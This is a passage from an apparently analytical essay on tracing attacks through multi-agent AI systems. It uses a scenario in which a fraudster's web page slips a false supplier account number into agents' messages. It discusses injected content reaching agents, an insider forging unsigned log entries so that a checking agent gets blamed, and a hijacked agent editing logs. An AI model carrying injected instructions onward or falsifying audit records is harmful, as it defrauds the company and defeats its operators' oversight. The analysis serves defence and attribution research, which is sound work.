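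ARGUS would be little help with the Norvik payment. It looks for claims that contradict what a model learned in training, and no model is likely to know Norvik's account number. Li and colleagues acknowledge that information that changes and comes from outside sources would need other defences. The corrective agent could look the number up in a supplier register, but a simple program at the point of payment could do that too.

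### When ordinary logs are enough

If two agents dispute an unsigned message that only they saw, and there is no outside evidence, finding the origin requires a verifiable history. But if one company runs all the agents and nobody has reason to doubt its logs, an investigator can look up what the Reader sent.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) offers some evidence that such logs can be enough. An auditor that read reorganised records of attacks found 96 per cent of the responsible agents on average, without any information about the particular attack. This figure doesn't show whether it also blamed innocent agents. The paper concludes that a well-organised record already contains most of the information needed for attribution.

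This result depends on the record being true. "Trusted operator" also has to include everyone who can change the log. The manufacturer may trust itself as a company, but the employee who set up the Summariser might also be able to edit its log. A hijacked agent with permission to write to the log directory could pose the same problem. The manufacturer could easily deal with later edits by sending a copy of each entry to a system that neither the employee nor the agents can change. That would not be enough if the harness wrote false entries, or if the manufacturer had to convince the Analyst's company.

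Zou and colleagues treat a verifiable history as necessary for tracing, but an operator also has to be able to interpret it. Even with accurate logs, the best methods for reading them identified the right agent in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of ordinary failures.

### The cost of blaming the wrong agent

Isolating an agent that played no part in the attack does more harm than leaving the attack untraced. The company loses the agent's work and may stop looking for the real entry point because it believes it has already found it.

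Suppose, in the earlier example, that each of the five daily messages that get through costs €100, and isolating any agent costs €300 a day in lost work. Isolating the agent that lets them in saves €500 a day. If the manufacturer picks the right agent with probability $p$, its expected daily gain is

$$500p-300$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 60 per cent. Two-thirds would be just enough, but those success rates come from failures that no attacker caused. If an attacker can mislead the investigator often enough to push $p$ below 60 per cent, the manufacturer does better by isolating nobody.

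An attacker may want the manufacturer to act on the wrong verdict. Suppose a Checker compares every account number with a supplier register, and the dishonest employee wants it removed. The employee could forge an entry in an unsigned log to show the Checker approving 7715. If the manufacturer then shut the Checker down, nothing would check the next false number. Systems that withdraw an agent's permissions automatically, as BlockA2A can, would give the manufacturer less time to notice the mistake.

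Judges can also blame the wrong agent when the fault is a missing action. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a robot struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had failed to issue a required stop order. The other agents' commands were all within their rules. Model judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless their instructions listed the agent that had failed to act as a possible culprit. If the Checker should have examined 7715 but never ran, a judge could similarly blame the Analyst because the Analyst left a message to read.

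Signed records reduce these risks but don't remove them. Signatures stopped the forged entries in Du and Chen's tests, but they can't restore a missing entry. In 450 deletion tests, their method, Audita, gave a range for each agent's responsibility when the evidence no longer supported a single value. The range always included the true value, and Audita flagged every deletion and identified who wrote the missing entry.

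Audita also produces evidence against an insider who makes an innocent agent contribute to the harm. The researchers tried 330 times to use this evidence to incriminate another innocent agent, and failed every time.

These protections assume that nobody steals a key and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination to an unrecorded channel, Audita failed to assign some of the responsibility, though in 1,200 trials it never assigned too much to anyone. It also works best when investigators can rerun the agents exactly, which they usually can't do with models that another company hosts. The simulations give a reason to prefer signed evidence when deciding whether to punish an agent or its operator, but they don't show how often the method would be right in a real company.

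### What tracing adds

The value of tracing depends on what the manufacturer wants to achieve.

| Aim | What the manufacturer can do without tracing | What tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Filter pages, limit what agents may do, check new account numbers | Blocking a source that took part in an earlier attack |
| Containment | Hold all payments or pause every agent | Pausing only the agents that received the false number |
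| Repair | Reset every agent and clear all memory | Correcting the affected notes and fixing the step that let the number in |
| Deterrence | Make fraud less profitable by blocking it | Making a particular person or company pay |
| Learning | Save attacks that got through and test new filters on them | Finding out which route they took and which check should have caught them |

Tracing helps least with prevention, because a defence has to work the first time an attack arrives, when there may be no earlier incident to trace. To contain an attack, the manufacturer needs to trace 7715 forwards to every agent that received it, which can matter more than tracing it back to its author. The manufacturer can pause everything first, then use the logs to decide what to switch back on.

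The best evidence for repair comes from Du and Chen's simulated factory. When they could make only one change, choosing it from Audita's findings prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as choosing one at random. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because an engineer with an ordinary log would probably do better than chance. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifiable record.

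Deterrence depends most on verifiability, since the manufacturer has to convince a court, an insurer or the other company. It also requires a link from the agent to someone who can be held responsible. A signed history might discourage the employee or the Analyst's company, because both have something to lose, but it would do little to deter an anonymous fraudster in another country. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of whether tracing deters attacks.

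Learning from an attack requires a copy of it and some idea of how it got through, but usually not proof that would satisfy an outsider. If the manufacturer saves the fraudster's page and sees that its filter missed the false number, it can add a check against the supplier register before it knows who wrote the page.

The premises therefore support a narrower claim than Zou and colleagues make. Defences against particular attacks can prevent much harm without tracing, but an attack that gets past them may keep returning if the operator can neither find where it entered nor block the harmful action some other way. The operator needs a verifiable history to find the entry point only when the available evidence comes from parties who might have falsified it, or when the operator has to prove the finding to someone who doesn't trust its logs.
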